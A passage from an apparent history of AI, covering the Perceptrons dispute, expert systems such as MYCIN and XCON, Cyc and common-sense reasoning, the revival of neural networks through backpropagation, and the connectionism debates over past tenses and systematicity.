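The book's results concern how many points a single unit must take input from as the picture grows. Some tasks stay easy, such as checking whether a shape is convex, meaning that it has no dents or holes. A shape is convex unless two of its points have a gap somewhere on the straight line between them, so units that take input from three points each can check this in a picture of any size. Parity, which is whether the number of active points is odd or even, is the hardest case, because at least one unit must take input from every point. Deciding whether a figure is all in one piece also requires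 units with more inputs as the picture grows.

The difficulty of detecting connectedness is easiest to see when each unit takes input from only a small area. One example is a figure made of three long parallel bars, with a short link at each end joining the middle bar to either the top or the bottom one. If both links go up, the bottom bar is separate, and if both go down, the top bar is separate. If one goes up and the other down, the figure is connected.

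When both links are up, the figure is disconnected, so the perceptron's total must be below its threshold. Moving only the left link or only the right link down connects the figure, so either change must raise the total past the threshold. No unit takes input from both ends of the figure, so moving both links down adds the two increases together, and the total is higher still. The perceptron therefore classifies the figure as connected when it isn't. This is the exclusive-or problem again, with the two ends of the figure as the inputs.

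All this applies to machines with one trainable layer. The book gives only a brief opinion on networks with more trainable layers, an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and calls confirming or rejecting that judgement an important research problem.

### What happened before the book came out

The dates don't fit very well with the usual story that *Perceptrons* stopped neural-network research. A version of that story appears in a Lehigh University library exhibit, *Perceptrons; an Introduction to Computational Geometry*, which says the book had a huge impact and temporarily made the subject unpopular. Minsky himself told an interviewer in 1981 that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons and "our book put a stop to those".

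The argument had begun in 1958, when ONR and Rosenblatt presented the perceptron to the press. *The New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the perceptron to eventually walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious. The demonstration was a simulation, run on an IBM computer, that learned to tell whether a square was on the left or the right and got 97 out of 100 correct. It grouped images by how much they overlapped, so it could not have told squares from triangles scattered over the same areas.

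Minsky, who had been at school with Rosenblatt, argued with him publicly at conferences. In 1961 Minsky wrote that such randomly wired networks could probably never recognise figures with two separate parts. Rosenblatt acknowledged these weaknesses. His 1962 book lists fifteen unsolved problems, and he considered separating a figure from its background one of the two most baffling.

Minsky and Papert decided to write their book in about 1963. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) admits that there was "some hostility" behind it and that they thought neural networks were a waste of research money. In the book, they dismiss most earlier writing on perceptrons as "without scientific value". Parts of it circulated before publication. Minsky and Papert (1968) issued the proofs of one chapter as an MIT memo, *Linear Separation and Learning*, which replaced a version from March of that year. By then,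 two of the three main research groups had already left the field.

Bernard Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff at Stanford University published their own learning rule in 1960. It makes bigger corrections when the weighted sum is further from the target. Widrow's group built a machine with 1,000 weights but never found a general way to train a second layer. Widrow told Olazaran that this failure, if anything, was why he stopped. Meanwhile, the rule worked very well in antennas that learned to filter out interference, and engineers later used it in modems and to remove echoes from telephone lines.

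The Stanford Research Institute (SRI) group, led by Charles Rosen, began work after a visit from Rosenblatt. Its machine, Minos, had 6,600 adjustable weights. In one test, Minos trained on 75 slides of military map symbols. It was still making about five errors per pass through those slides after 75 passes, when the projector broke. Rosen said that the group never worked out how to train more than one layer. Its Army money had run out by 1966. The group hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, to teach it LISP, and turned to building the robot Shakey. Raphael co-wrote the 1968 A* paper with Nils Nilsson, who had worked on Minos, and Peter Hart, who had joined the group in 1966.

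Rosenblatt continued his research at Cornell University, where he worked on a perceptron that was supposed to see, hear and speak. It was named Tobermory, after a talking cat in a short story. But he couldn't raise enough money. ONR's Marvin Denicoff recalled that his office could offer about $40,000 or $50,000, while the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) could offer hundreds of thousands or even millions. Denicoff was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before the book appeared. A colleague at Cornell blamed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited Pentagon funding from 1970 to research with direct military relevance. Rosenblatt died in a sailing accident in July 1971, on his 43rd birthday.

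Competition for funding clearly contributed to the loss of support. ARPA provided about three quarters of American AI funding in the ten years from 1964 and concentrated the money in a few centres of symbolic AI, including Minsky's at MIT. These centres also had the best computers, while the SRI group had no computer for simulating its networks until June 1964. The SRI group won ARPA money by moving to symbolic robotics, but it already had technical reasons to move.

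### How a controversy closes

Olazaran explains the outcome with an idea from the sociologist Harry Collins. In principle, evidence alone never settles a scientific dispute, because each side can always reinterpret it. A controversy "closes" when one side can no longer gather enough researchers, money and equipment to keep defending its interpretation. Other researchers then build on the winning view, which eventually comes to seem self-evident.

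David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, offered another interpretation of Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* in a 1970 review. He accepted the theorems but pointed out that people can't see whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots either, so failing at parity hardly counts against a model of human perception. He also wrote that Rosenblatt's group had regarded the single-layer machine as a "temporary handhold" on the way to networks with more layers and feedback. By then, few researchers were left to take up his argument.

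People nevertheless took theorems about single-layer networks to apply to all neural networks. Papert later agreed that the book had proved "something much less than this". In their 1975 lecture, Newell and Simon counted the lack of specific competing hypotheses as evidence for their own hypothesis. Olazaran later attributed the "official" interpretation of the theorems to symbolic AI's rise and need for legitimacy. He added that the revival of neural networks in the 1980s led people to rewrite the history.

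The thesis goes further and claims that nothing in Minsky and Papert's criticism was intrinsically more compelling than the replies to it, which is hard to accept. The exclusive-or inequalities are not open to interpretation, and nobody had a working method for training several layers. Widrow, Rosen and Nilsson, who had all been on the losing side, brought up the lack of such a method themselves, though they were speaking more than twenty years later. The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that the limits of one layer were real, but that money, reputation and the apparent success of symbolic AI had a lot to do with why the whole approach was abandoned.

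### Were the machines too slow?

Another explanation is that neural networks came too early. Rosenblatt called the Mark I's motors and wiring "intolerable solutions for very large systems". Marshall Yovits, who had funded him at ONR, thought a large machine would have been pointless with the technology of the time. In an online discussion of *The Perceptron Controversy*, one commenter argues that even later, special hardware for neural networks would have needed an unaffordable amount of silicon. Conventional computers saved silicon by reusing one small circuit.

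This explains why nobody could have built a large, useful network in the 1960s, but not why nobody could train a tiny one. In a 1980s experiment that Papert describes, a small network learned exclusive-or after 2,232 steps of training with backpropagation, the method that the earlier groups had lacked. The computer that simulated Rosenblatt's perceptron in 1958 could have done that much arithmetic in minutes.

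## Expert systems and hand-written knowledge, 1970–1993

While neural-network research was losing support, symbolic AI was moving away from general methods such as GPS. The chemistry program DENDRAL depended on human knowledge, which Lighthill had seen as a setback. Its developers at Stanford University, led by Edward Feigenbaum and Joshua Lederberg, concluded instead that if expert knowledge made programs work, researchers should collect more of it.

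The programs that followed were called expert systems. MYCIN was one of the first, and *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes its two main parts. The *knowledge base* holds the facts and rules of the subject, and the *inference engine* applies them to a case. In principle, an expert can change the knowledge base without changing the inference engine.

### A consultation with MYCIN

Edward Shortliffe, then a medical student, began MYCIN with colleagues at Stanford in about 1972. The program advised doctors on antibiotics for blood infections and, later, meningitis. Doctors often have to prescribe before the laboratory has identified the bacterium, so they choose drugs that work against the most likely and most dangerous bacteria.

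The original program had 200 rules, each with an English translation. One example rule in Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* has three conditions: the organism is Gram-negative (the result of a dye test that sorts bacteria into two groups), is rod-shaped and grows in air. If all three hold, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*.

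MYCIN uses *backward chaining*, which means that it starts from the decision it has to make and works back to the facts it needs:

1. The top rule recommends drugs if the patient has an organism that requires treatment, so the program has to find out whether there is one.
2. Another rule states that an organism requires treatment if it is causing significant disease. The program now has to establish that.
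3. Five rules bear on significance. According to one, an organism from a normally sterile part of the body is probably significant, so the program needs to know where the sample came from.
4. No rule can work that out, so MYCIN asks the doctor.

If the doctor answers "blood", the program can complete step 3 and return to step 2, because blood is normally sterile. Later, when it tries to identify the organism, the rule about Enterobacteriaceae leads it to ask about the stain and the shape. The doctor can type WHY at any question to see the rules behind it.

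Medical evidence is rarely conclusive, so MYCIN attaches a *certainty factor* to each fact and rule, from −1 (disproved) to 1 (definite). Suppose the doctor is certain that the organism is Gram-negative (1.0), fairly sure that it is a rod (0.8) and less sure that it grows in air (0.6). The program multiplies the lowest of these, 0.6, by the rule's certainty factor, 0.8, to give the conclusion a certainty factor of 0.48.

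If two rules support the same conclusion with positive factors X and Y, the combined factor is

Z = X + Y(1 − X)

Two rules with factors of 0.6 and 0.4 combine to give 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76. The first rule leaves a gap of 0.4 below certainty, and the second closes 40% of it. Taking the rules in the other order gives the same answer.

The formula has the same weakness as Graham's spam filter, because it treats related evidence as independent. A fever and a high white-cell count are both signs of a severe infection, but if each had its own rule, both rules would count in full. Twenty rules that each contributed only 0.2 would raise the certainty of a conclusion to 0.99. In *Major Lessons from This Work*, MYCIN's developers admit that their probabilistic justification for certainty factors was flawed. The factors also mixed how likely an infection was with how dangerous it would be to leave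 it untreated. They worked well enough because MYCIN only had to separate strong candidates from weak ones, and the experts never needed more than four or five degrees of strength. Certainty factors became the standard method in rule-based systems, though researchers later turned to networks of proper probabilities.

### The 1979 evaluation, and why hospitals didn't use MYCIN

Yu, Fagan and colleagues tested MYCIN on ten difficult meningitis cases in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. A doctor who didn't know how MYCIN worked chose the cases from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five infectious-disease specialists from the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student all prescribed from the same written summaries. The tenth prescription for each case was the treatment the patient had received.

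Eight specialists from other institutions then judged the prescriptions in random order, without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a computer program.

| Prescriber | "Acceptable" ratings out of 80 | Cases (of 10) approved by most judges | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
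| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN beat the best specialist by two ratings out of 80, so it is fair to conclude that it did about as well as the specialists. The 65% sounds low partly because the judges disagreed. In one of the three cases where MYCIN did not win a majority, it prescribed penicillin alone, as four of the judges had. The other four wanted a second drug as well and marked MYCIN's prescription unacceptable.

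The developers had intended to try MYCIN on hospital wards but never did, and they stopped work on its medical knowledge in 1978. The program ran only on expensive research computers, and it covered too few diseases to be worth the cost. Consultations were long, and doctors couldn't volunteer a fact that would have made a line of questions unnecessary. The doctors nearby worked in a teaching hospital and either didn't need the help or didn't want it. The developers later called it "naive" to have assumed that a program that performed well on a real problem would find users.

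### XCON at Digital Equipment

Expert systems had their first big commercial success in a Digital Equipment Corporation computer factory. Customers could choose from hundreds of components, so most orders were one of a kind. Some included incompatible parts, and others lacked something essential. According to Polit's *R1 And Beyond*, technical editors checked each order and wrote assembly instructions, which held up production. Many attempts to automate the job had failed.

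John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote a rule-based program for it, called R1 and later renamed XCON. It worked forwards from the order. At each step it looked for rules whose conditions matched the partly finished design and applied one of them, preferring the most specific. In a typical rule, if the program had chosen a certain kind of module and found a rack with enough free slots, it next checked for panel space.

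McDermott writes in *The Formative Years* that he had expected the program to try arrangements and reject the bad ones. Unlike the earlier search programs, however, it never had to undo a step, because it had enough knowledge to place the components in a suitable order. It had about three options at each of roughly 1,000 steps, but the rules nearly always determined the right one.

In late 1979 six experts checked XCON's work on 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Ten were in details that human configurers didn't normally work out. Digital began using the program regularly in January 1980. By the late 1980s, according to Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*, it configured almost every Digital computer and saved the company $25 million a year. The savings figure has to be an estimate, since Digital couldn't run the same factories without XCON for comparison.

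Other companies followed. Time reports that IBM had 50 such systems running, while the chemical company Du Pont had 200 and expected to have 2,000 by 1990.

### What it cost to write the rules and keep them

Experts couldn't just list what they knew. McDermott's first version of XCON had about 250 rules and could handle simple orders, and he guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed. Five months later it had 750 rules, so the special cases had taken twice as many as the basic task. Most of this knowledge came out only when an expert saw the program make a mistake and explained what was wrong. Drawing it out, which became known as *knowledge engineering*, was slow and took up the time of people whose expertise was scarce.

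The way experts use their knowledge was also hard to capture. One of MYCIN's doctors would look for the skin lesions typical of *Pseudomonas* bacteria only if he already suspected *Pseudomonas*. An ordinary rule couldn't express this, because the program would have had to identify the organism before it could apply the rule that helped identify it. Shortliffe had to add a procedure that held back such rules until all the others had run.

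The rules then had to be kept up to date, and Polit thought this maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. Digital's engineers needed about a year, and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could maintain XCON themselves. By 1987 the program had 6,200 rules. About half of them changed every year, or around 12 every working day, mainly because Digital's products changed.

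Each change could also affect other rules. Because XCON chose the most specific matching rule, a new rule with one extra condition could override an old one that had worked for years. Even MYCIN's rules, which were supposed to be independent, influenced each other. The program ignored any hypothesis with a certainty factor of 0.2 or less. Two rules at 0.1 each combined to give only 0.19, which still had no effect. The developers sometimes chose numbers with this cut-off in mind.

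The third difficulty was *brittleness*. An expert system could perform well on the cases its rules covered and fail absurdly just outside them. McCarthy gave an example in his 1984 article *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*. If a doctor told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would die long before then. MYCIN had rules for killing bacteria but none for keeping the patient alive in the meantime. The developers also had to add a rule that male patients aren't pregnant, to stop the program from asking pointless questions.

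### Semantic networks, frames and description logics

Part of the trouble was the rule format. MYCIN used the same kind of if-then rule to store causes ("streptomycin can cause deafness"), parts of definitions ("all *E. coli* are Gram-negative"), and statistical correlations ("meningitis outbreaks go with crowded housing"). This made the knowledge base harder to maintain and useless for teaching students. Researchers in *knowledge representation* were developing formats with more structure.

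A *semantic network* stores concepts as points and the relations between them as labelled links. If *E. coli* has an "is a" link to Enterobacteriaceae, and Enterobacteriaceae has a "stain" link to Gram-negative, a program can follow the two links and conclude that *E. coli* is Gram-negative. Nobody has to store that fact separately for every species in the family. MYCIN's developers tried a semantic network first but had trouble building one for untidy medical knowledge, and the doctors found rules easier to understand.

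The links could also be ambiguous. "This organism is an *E. coli*" and "*E. coli* is a species" both seem to need an "is a" link, but a program that follows one and then the other will conclude that this organism is a species. The first link means that the organism belongs to a class, and the second describes the class itself.

In 1974 Minsky proposed *frames*, data structures that describe what a type of thing is usually like. A frame for a room has slots for walls, windows and furniture, many with default values. A program entering a room can assume there is a ceiling without checking, and it replaces any default that turns out to be wrong. This is efficient, but if every slot is only a default, nothing defines a room, and a program could describe an ocean as a room with no walls, ceiling or furniture.

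*Description logics*, which grew out of a system called KL-ONE in the late 1970s, restored strict definitions. Here are two, with a fact that connects them:

- Bacterial meningitis = meningitis that has some bacterium as its cause.
- Tuberculous meningitis = meningitis that has some tuberculosis bacterium as its cause.
- Every tuberculosis bacterium is a bacterium.

A program can deduce from these that tuberculous meningitis is a kind of bacterial meningitis, although nobody wrote that down. It can build a hierarchy of concepts this way and detect definitions that contradict each other. But keeping this kind of deduction tractable requires limiting what the language can express. In 1984 Ronald Brachman and Hector Levesque showed that adding one harmless-looking construction to a simple description language made such deduction intractable in the worst case.

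These formats have lasted better than the expert systems. An *ontology* is a formal vocabulary of the concepts in a subject and the relations between them. OWL, the web's standard ontology language since 2004, is based on description logic. So is SNOMED CT, a medical vocabulary of more than 350,000 concepts that hospitals use in patient records. *Knowledge graphs*, such as the one behind Google's information boxes, are closer to semantic networks. They store facts as triples, such as "Paris, capital of, France", much as MYCIN stored an organism, a property and its value. Most support only simple reasoning. Their builders get facts largely from databases, volunteers and automatic extraction from text, and so have mostly avoided the slow work of interviewing experts.

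### Cyc and the attempt to write down common sense

Douglas Lenat thought more knowledge would cure brittleness. His earlier programs, which searched for new mathematical ideas, had started well and then run out of useful things to try. He concluded that a program needs the background knowledge that every adult takes for granted, for example that people stay dead after they die. Books leave this out because their readers already know it, so in 1984 Lenat set out to have people write it in logic. The project, Cyc, began at MCC, a Texas research consortium of American companies, and moved to Lenat's company Cycorp ten years later. He expected that once Cyc contained enough knowledge, it would learn the rest by reading.

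In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years of work. In *CYC* (1995), he reported about 100,000 concepts and a million handwritten axioms after a "person-century" of effort. That is 10,000 axioms per person per year, or roughly 40 every working day, so the writing went much faster than he had estimated. But four times his minimum number of rules still wasn't enough. Liu's *Cyc* puts the total after 40 years at 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years.

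Cyc eventually found customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how Cyc spotted a possible case of insider dealing. An organisational chart showed that two people had sat next to each other several years earlier, and Cyc had a rule that people who sit next to each other know each other. This is the kind of rule Lenat was after, because no specialist in financial crime would think to write it down.

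Cyc never learned by itself on the scale Lenat had predicted. Liu finds no evidence that it has general intelligence and complains about the company's secrecy, which made outside tests difficult. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, is kinder and calls Cyc "a magnificent experiment", though he never managed to use it himself. One project can't prove that the idea is impossible, but Cyc had four decades and a clear plan, so impatience is a poor explanation for the result.

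### The frame and qualification problems

Common-sense reasoning also has to handle change, which brings back the frame problem that STRIPS had mostly avoided. With 100 actions and 1,000 kinds of fact, a purely logical program might need up to 100,000 axioms such as "painting a wall doesn't move the table".

The obvious remedy is to assume by default that everything stays the same unless there is a reason for it to change. This rule is surprisingly hard to state correctly. In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott described a case in which somebody loads a gun, waits and then fires it at a man. By default the gun stays loaded and the man stays alive. In the sensible story he dies, which breaks one default. But the logics of the time equally allowed a story in which the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and he survives, because that also breaks only one default.

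Raymond Reiter published a neat solution for many cases in 1991. It uses one axiom for each kind of fact, which for the location of an object would be:

After an action, an object is at a place if and only if the action moved it there, or it was already there and the action didn't move it away.

This takes 1,000 axioms instead of 100,000. The gun stays loaded because waiting isn't on the list of things that unload it. As with STRIPS, someone still has to make sure each list is complete.

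The *qualification problem* is that nobody can list every condition that must hold for a rule to apply. Cyc's rule about neighbours fails if one of them works nights, the chart is out of date, or one joined the week after the other left. McCarthy's 1980 example was a puzzle about crossing a river in a rowing boat. To prove that a solution works, a program would have to be given the facts that the boat has oars, that it doesn't leak, and so on indefinitely.

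McCarthy's answer was *circumscription*, which lets a program assume that nothing is abnormal unless its facts imply that it is. The rule becomes "people who sit next to each other know each other, unless something is abnormal", and the program withdraws its conclusion if it learns about the night shift. In ordinary logic, new facts never cancel an old conclusion. With circumscription, the program can reason without a complete list of exceptions, but it still needs to be told that night shifts matter, and the computation is generally harder than ordinary deduction.

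### Dreyfus's criticism and the replies

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that no amount of work on the logic would help. He had attacked AI in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation and expanded his argument in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that people understand things against a background of bodily skills and shared practices, and that this background is not a set of facts.

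One of his examples is betting on a horse race. A program could do fairly well with the facts in the racing form, such as the horse's age and past results. But sometimes the decisive fact is that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A human bettor sees that such facts matter on hearing about them, without keeping a list of possibilities. If a program used rules to decide what is relevant, it would need further rules to decide when those applied, and the regress has no obvious end.

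In *Mind over Machine* (1986), Dreyfus and his brother Stuart applied this to expert systems. They argued that beginners follow rules, while experts recognise a situation and respond to it. An expert who has to state rules falls back on the rules beginners use, so a program built from those rules should be competent at best.

In its evaluation, MYCIN prescribed as well as the specialists, which is evidence against that prediction. It doesn't refute the broader argument, because a person had already examined the patient and decided which facts were worth recording in the written summary MYCIN worked from.

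Papert replied to Dreyfus in a 1968 memo subtitled *A Budget of Fallacies*. He and others enjoyed pointing out that Dreyfus, who had mocked the weakness of chess programs, lost to one at MIT in 1967. Dreyfus said he had only described the programs of the time. Simon's more substantial answer was that experts do often see the solution at once, but they do so by recognising one of many thousands of stored patterns, which a program could store too. XCON, which matched patterns and hardly searched, fits his account rather well. McCarthy treated the difficulties as technical problems to be solved with better logics, and Lenat responded by building Cyc.

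Dreyfus was right about how hard it would be to write down ordinary background knowledge. However, he argued mainly against using explicit facts and rules, so his argument was much weaker against machines that learned from examples.

### The collapse of the market

The expert-system boom had created a market for special hardware. Lisp, the language of most AI programs, ran slowly on ordinary computers, so Symbolics, Lisp Machines Inc. and others sold workstations designed for it, often for more than $50,000. By 1987 cheaper general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun could run Lisp about as well, and many companies were rewriting their expert systems in more common languages. Time magazine noted that even the most sophisticated systems were now available on personal computers. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt that year, and Symbolics began a long decline.

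The hardware would probably have lost its market even if expert systems had worked as well as promised. But the software companies suffered too, as customers discovered how much maintenance cost and how few problems were as well suited to rules as Digital's. People mostly stopped calling hand-written rules AI, but kept using them where the rules were already explicit or somebody had to be able to check them, as in tax software and hospital warnings about dangerous drug combinations.

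Japan had made the largest public bet on symbolic methods. Its Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build computers with many processors that would reason using logic, understand language and hold large stores of knowledge. The announcement alarmed other governments and companies, and helped bring about MCC and the British programme that revived AI funding after the Lighthill report.

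When the project ended in 1992, it had cost more than $400 million. Its researchers had built machines with up to 512 processors that could carry out over 100 million logical inferences a second, which met the lower end of the original target. But ordinary processors had improved so quickly that there was little reason to buy special ones, and the hoped-for applications in language and common-sense reasoning hadn't appeared. The ministry offered the software free to anyone.

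## The return of neural networks and the dispute over structured thought, 1986–2026

Neural networks came back while companies were still buying expert systems. The main obstacle had been the lack of targets for the *hidden units*, which are the units between input and output. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised *backpropagation*, a method that works out corrections for the hidden units too. Paul Werbos had described a version in his 1974 doctoral thesis, but the 1986 work showed hidden units learning useful features by themselves, and many more people read it.

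### How backpropagation works

A perceptron's units switch abruptly from 0 to 1. A small change to a weight therefore usually makes no difference to the output, and there is no way to tell whether the change was a good one. Backpropagation needs units that respond gradually. A common choice is

output = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

where x is the weighted total of the inputs minus the threshold. The output is 0.5 when the total equals the threshold, and it approaches 0 or 1 as the total moves away. Every small change to a weight now moves the final answer slightly, and calculus gives the direction and the amount.

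Exclusive-or, which a single unit can't compute, is a convenient example. The network here has inputs A and B, two hidden units and one output unit. When both inputs are on, the output should be 0. With the starting weights in the table below, the first hidden unit has a total input of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and outputs 0.818. The second has a total input of 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and outputs 0.622. The output unit receives 0.818 − 0.622 = 0.195 (calculated before rounding) and outputs 0.549, which is much too high.

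The program then works backwards:

1. It calculates an error signal for the output unit, (target − output) × output × (1 − output). Here that is −0.549 × 0.549 × 0.451 = −0.136.
2. It passes this signal back through the connecting weights. Each hidden unit's error signal is the output unit's signal × the connecting weight × the hidden unit's output × (1 − that output). This gives −0.136 × 1 × 0.818 × 0.182 = −0.020 for the first hidden unit and −0.136 × (−1) × 0.622 × 0.378 = +0.032 for the second.
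3. It changes each weight by the learning rate (here 1) × the unit's error signal × the input arriving through that weight. Thresholds move by the error signal in the opposite direction.

| Unit | Starting values | After one correction | One complete solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden unit | A 1, B 1, threshold 0.5 | A 0.980, B 0.980, threshold 0.520 | A 10, B 10, threshold 5 |
| Second hidden unit | A 1, B 1, threshold 1.5 | A 1.032, B 1.032, threshold 1.468 | A 10, B 10, threshold 15 |
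| Output unit | first 1, second −1, threshold 0 | first 0.889, second −1.085, threshold 0.136 | first 10, second −10, threshold 5 |

After this one correction, the output for the same inputs falls from 0.549 to 0.471. Training repeats the procedure for all four combinations of inputs, often thousands of times. In the complete solution, the first hidden unit responds when at least one input is on, and the second only when both are. The output unit subtracts the second unit's response from the first's, giving 0.992 when exactly one input is on and 0.007 otherwise.

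The starting values here are already partway to a solution, which keeps the example short. Real training starts from small random weights. They must be random because two hidden units that started with the same weights would receive identical corrections and stay identical.

Backpropagation removed the need for anyone to supply targets for the hidden units. It also takes little computation, since one forward pass and one backward pass give the corrections for every weight. But unlike the perceptron's learning rule, it is not guaranteed to find good weights when they exist. It only makes changes that reduce the error locally, so it can settle on poor weights.

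### A network that learned past tenses

Once a training method was available, connectionism became a serious rival to the symbolic view of the mind. Connectionism is the programme in cognitive science that explains thought in terms of neural networks. Its best-known early model dealt with a small part of English grammar.

Children usually go through three stages with irregular verbs. At first they use a few common past tenses correctly, such as "came" and "went". Later they start saying "comed" and "goed", which they are unlikely to have learned from adults. Eventually they get both regular and irregular verbs right. Jean Berko also found in 1958 that young children could often add the regular ending to invented verbs such as "rick". Many researchers took these findings as strong evidence that children learn a rule.

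Rumelhart and McClelland argued in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986) that a network could form past tenses as if it followed a rule without containing that rule. Their network had 460 input units for a verb's basic form and 460 output units for its past tense, with a weight on each of the 211,600 connections. It had no hidden units and learned by Rosenblatt's old perceptron rule rather than backpropagation, though it did more than any other model to revive the argument over connectionism.

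The input code broke each word into overlapping groups of three sounds. "Came" becomes start–k–a, k–a–m and a–m–end. There were more than 40,000 possible groups, too many for the computers of the time, so each unit stood for a combination of broader features, such as a vowel between two consonants that stop the airflow. Similar words switched on many of the same units, so what the network learned about one verb affected similar verbs.

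Training began with ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular. After ten passes through these, the researchers added 410 more verbs, 334 of them regular, and continued for another 190 passes. The network had been doing well on the irregular verbs, but it got much worse at them as soon as the new verbs were added. For about the next 20 passes, forms such as "gived" were stronger than the correct ones. Training on so many regular verbs had shifted the weights towards "-ed", and it took much more training to adjust them for the exceptions. By the end, the network made almost no errors on the 420 verbs.

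The network also got over 90% of the individual sound features right on 86 verbs it had never seen. Its answers included "wept" for "weep" and "clung" for "cling", so it had picked up some of the patterns among irregular verbs as well as the regular one.

### What Pinker and Prince found

In 1988 the psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince took the model apart. Pinker and Prince, in *On Language and Connectionism*, looked at the 72 regular verbs among those 86 and counted 24 failures. Six verbs, including "jump" and "pump", produced no answer above the strength that Rumelhart and McClelland had set as a threshold. The other 18 produced at least one wrong answer. Some were very strange:

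| Verb | The network's past tense |
|---|---|
| mail | membled |
| tour | toureder |
| squat | squawked |
| type | typeded |
| sip | sepped |

This count is strict, because for 12 of those 18 verbs the correct form passed the threshold too, so only 12 of the 72 had no correct answer. Still, as Pinker and Prince point out, no adult hesitates between "kid" and "kidded" or is at a loss for the past tense of "soak".

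They thought the network failed because it lacked a variable. In the rule for regular verbs, "take the stem and add the ending", "stem" is a variable that can stand for any verb, whatever it sounds like. The network could only connect particular sounds with particular sounds. It had no general rule to apply when a new verb shared too few sounds with the verbs in the training set, or shared them with the wrong verbs.

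The input code was also faulty. In Oykangand, an Australian language, *albal* means "straight" and *albalbal* means "ramrod straight", but both words break down into the same five groups of three symbols, so the network could not have distinguished them.

The most damaging criticism concerns the network's widely admired success in reproducing the rise and fall of children's mistakes such as "speaked". Pinker and Prince sketched a learner that forms rules from examples. After "walk/walked" and "tip/tipped", it merges two narrow rules into a broader one about adding a "t" sound. Each rule grows stronger with every verb that fits it, and the rules compete. This learner would also start saying "speaked" once it had met enough regular verbs, so we can't tell from the rise and fall of such mistakes whether children use a network or rules. The timing of the network's mistakes also depended on the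 jump from 10 verbs to 420, which Rumelhart and McClelland admitted was more abrupt than anything a child experiences.

Many of these faults were specific to this network and its encoding, and later networks with hidden layers and better encodings avoided a good number of them. The broader dispute continued for decades. McClelland and Patterson's *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections* sets out the competing predictions. Pinker's theory, in which people combine a rule with a memory for exceptions, predicts that children acquire the regular ending suddenly, that they apply it regardless of a verb's sound or meaning, and that brain damage can impair the rule separately. The connectionist theory predicts the opposite in each case. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) found it unclear who had "won", though they thought the model had drawn much more attention to the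 statistics of language.

### The argument from systematicity

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn had a more general objection, which didn't depend on the mistakes of any one network. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, started from an ordinary fact about thinking, which they called *systematicity*. The ability to think one thought brings with it the ability to think others with related contents. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

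1. Whoever can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John".
2. A symbol system explains this. The two thoughts have the same parts, arranged by the same rules, so a mind that can construct one can construct the other.
3. Connectionist representations have no such parts and structure. A network could have one unit for "John loves Mary" and none for "Mary loves John".
4. Therefore the mind, at the level of thoughts, is not a connectionist network.

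A connectionist might answer by building a network that handles both sentences. The second half of the argument addresses this reply with a dilemma, which *Systematicity redux* summarises: a connectionist theory that can't explain systematicity is inadequate, and one that explains it only by implementing a symbol system in a network isn't an alternative to the symbolic theory. The network would then describe only the hardware, much as a circuit diagram describes what a word processor runs on. Fodor and Pylyshyn were happy to accept networks in that role.

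Premise 3 is the most open to attack. *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* (Chater and Oaksford, 1990) replied that connectionists had already made numerous attempts to represent structure in networks, so structure couldn't be what separated the two sides. Premise 2 is also weaker than it looks. A programmer can write a symbolic program that accepts "John loves Mary" and rejects "Mary loves John". Symbols make systematicity easy to achieve, but something else has to ensure that the rules are general. If connectionists must show that their architecture guarantees systematicity, it is fair to ask the same of the symbolic side.

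### Smolensky's tensor products

Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist who had contributed to the 1986 connectionist work, gave the most precise answer to premise 3. His *tensor product representations*, published in full in 1990, encode a structure as a vector without giving each part a separate place in it.

Simply adding up vectors for the words doesn't work. If John is (2, 1) and Mary is (1, 3), the sum is (3, 4) whoever loves whom. Smolensky therefore also gave each position in the structure, or *role*, a vector of its own. Let the subject role be (1, 1) and the object role (1, −1), and leave out the verb to save space. To bind a word to a role, multiply each number in the word's vector by each number in the role's vector:

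- John as subject: (2×1, 2×1, 1×1, 1×1) = (2, 2, 1, 1)
- Mary as object: (1×1, 1×−1, 3×1, 3×−1) = (1, −1, 3, −3)
- "John loves Mary" is the sum: (3, 1, 4, −2)

The same procedure gives (3, −1, 4, 2) for "Mary loves John", so the two thoughts now differ.

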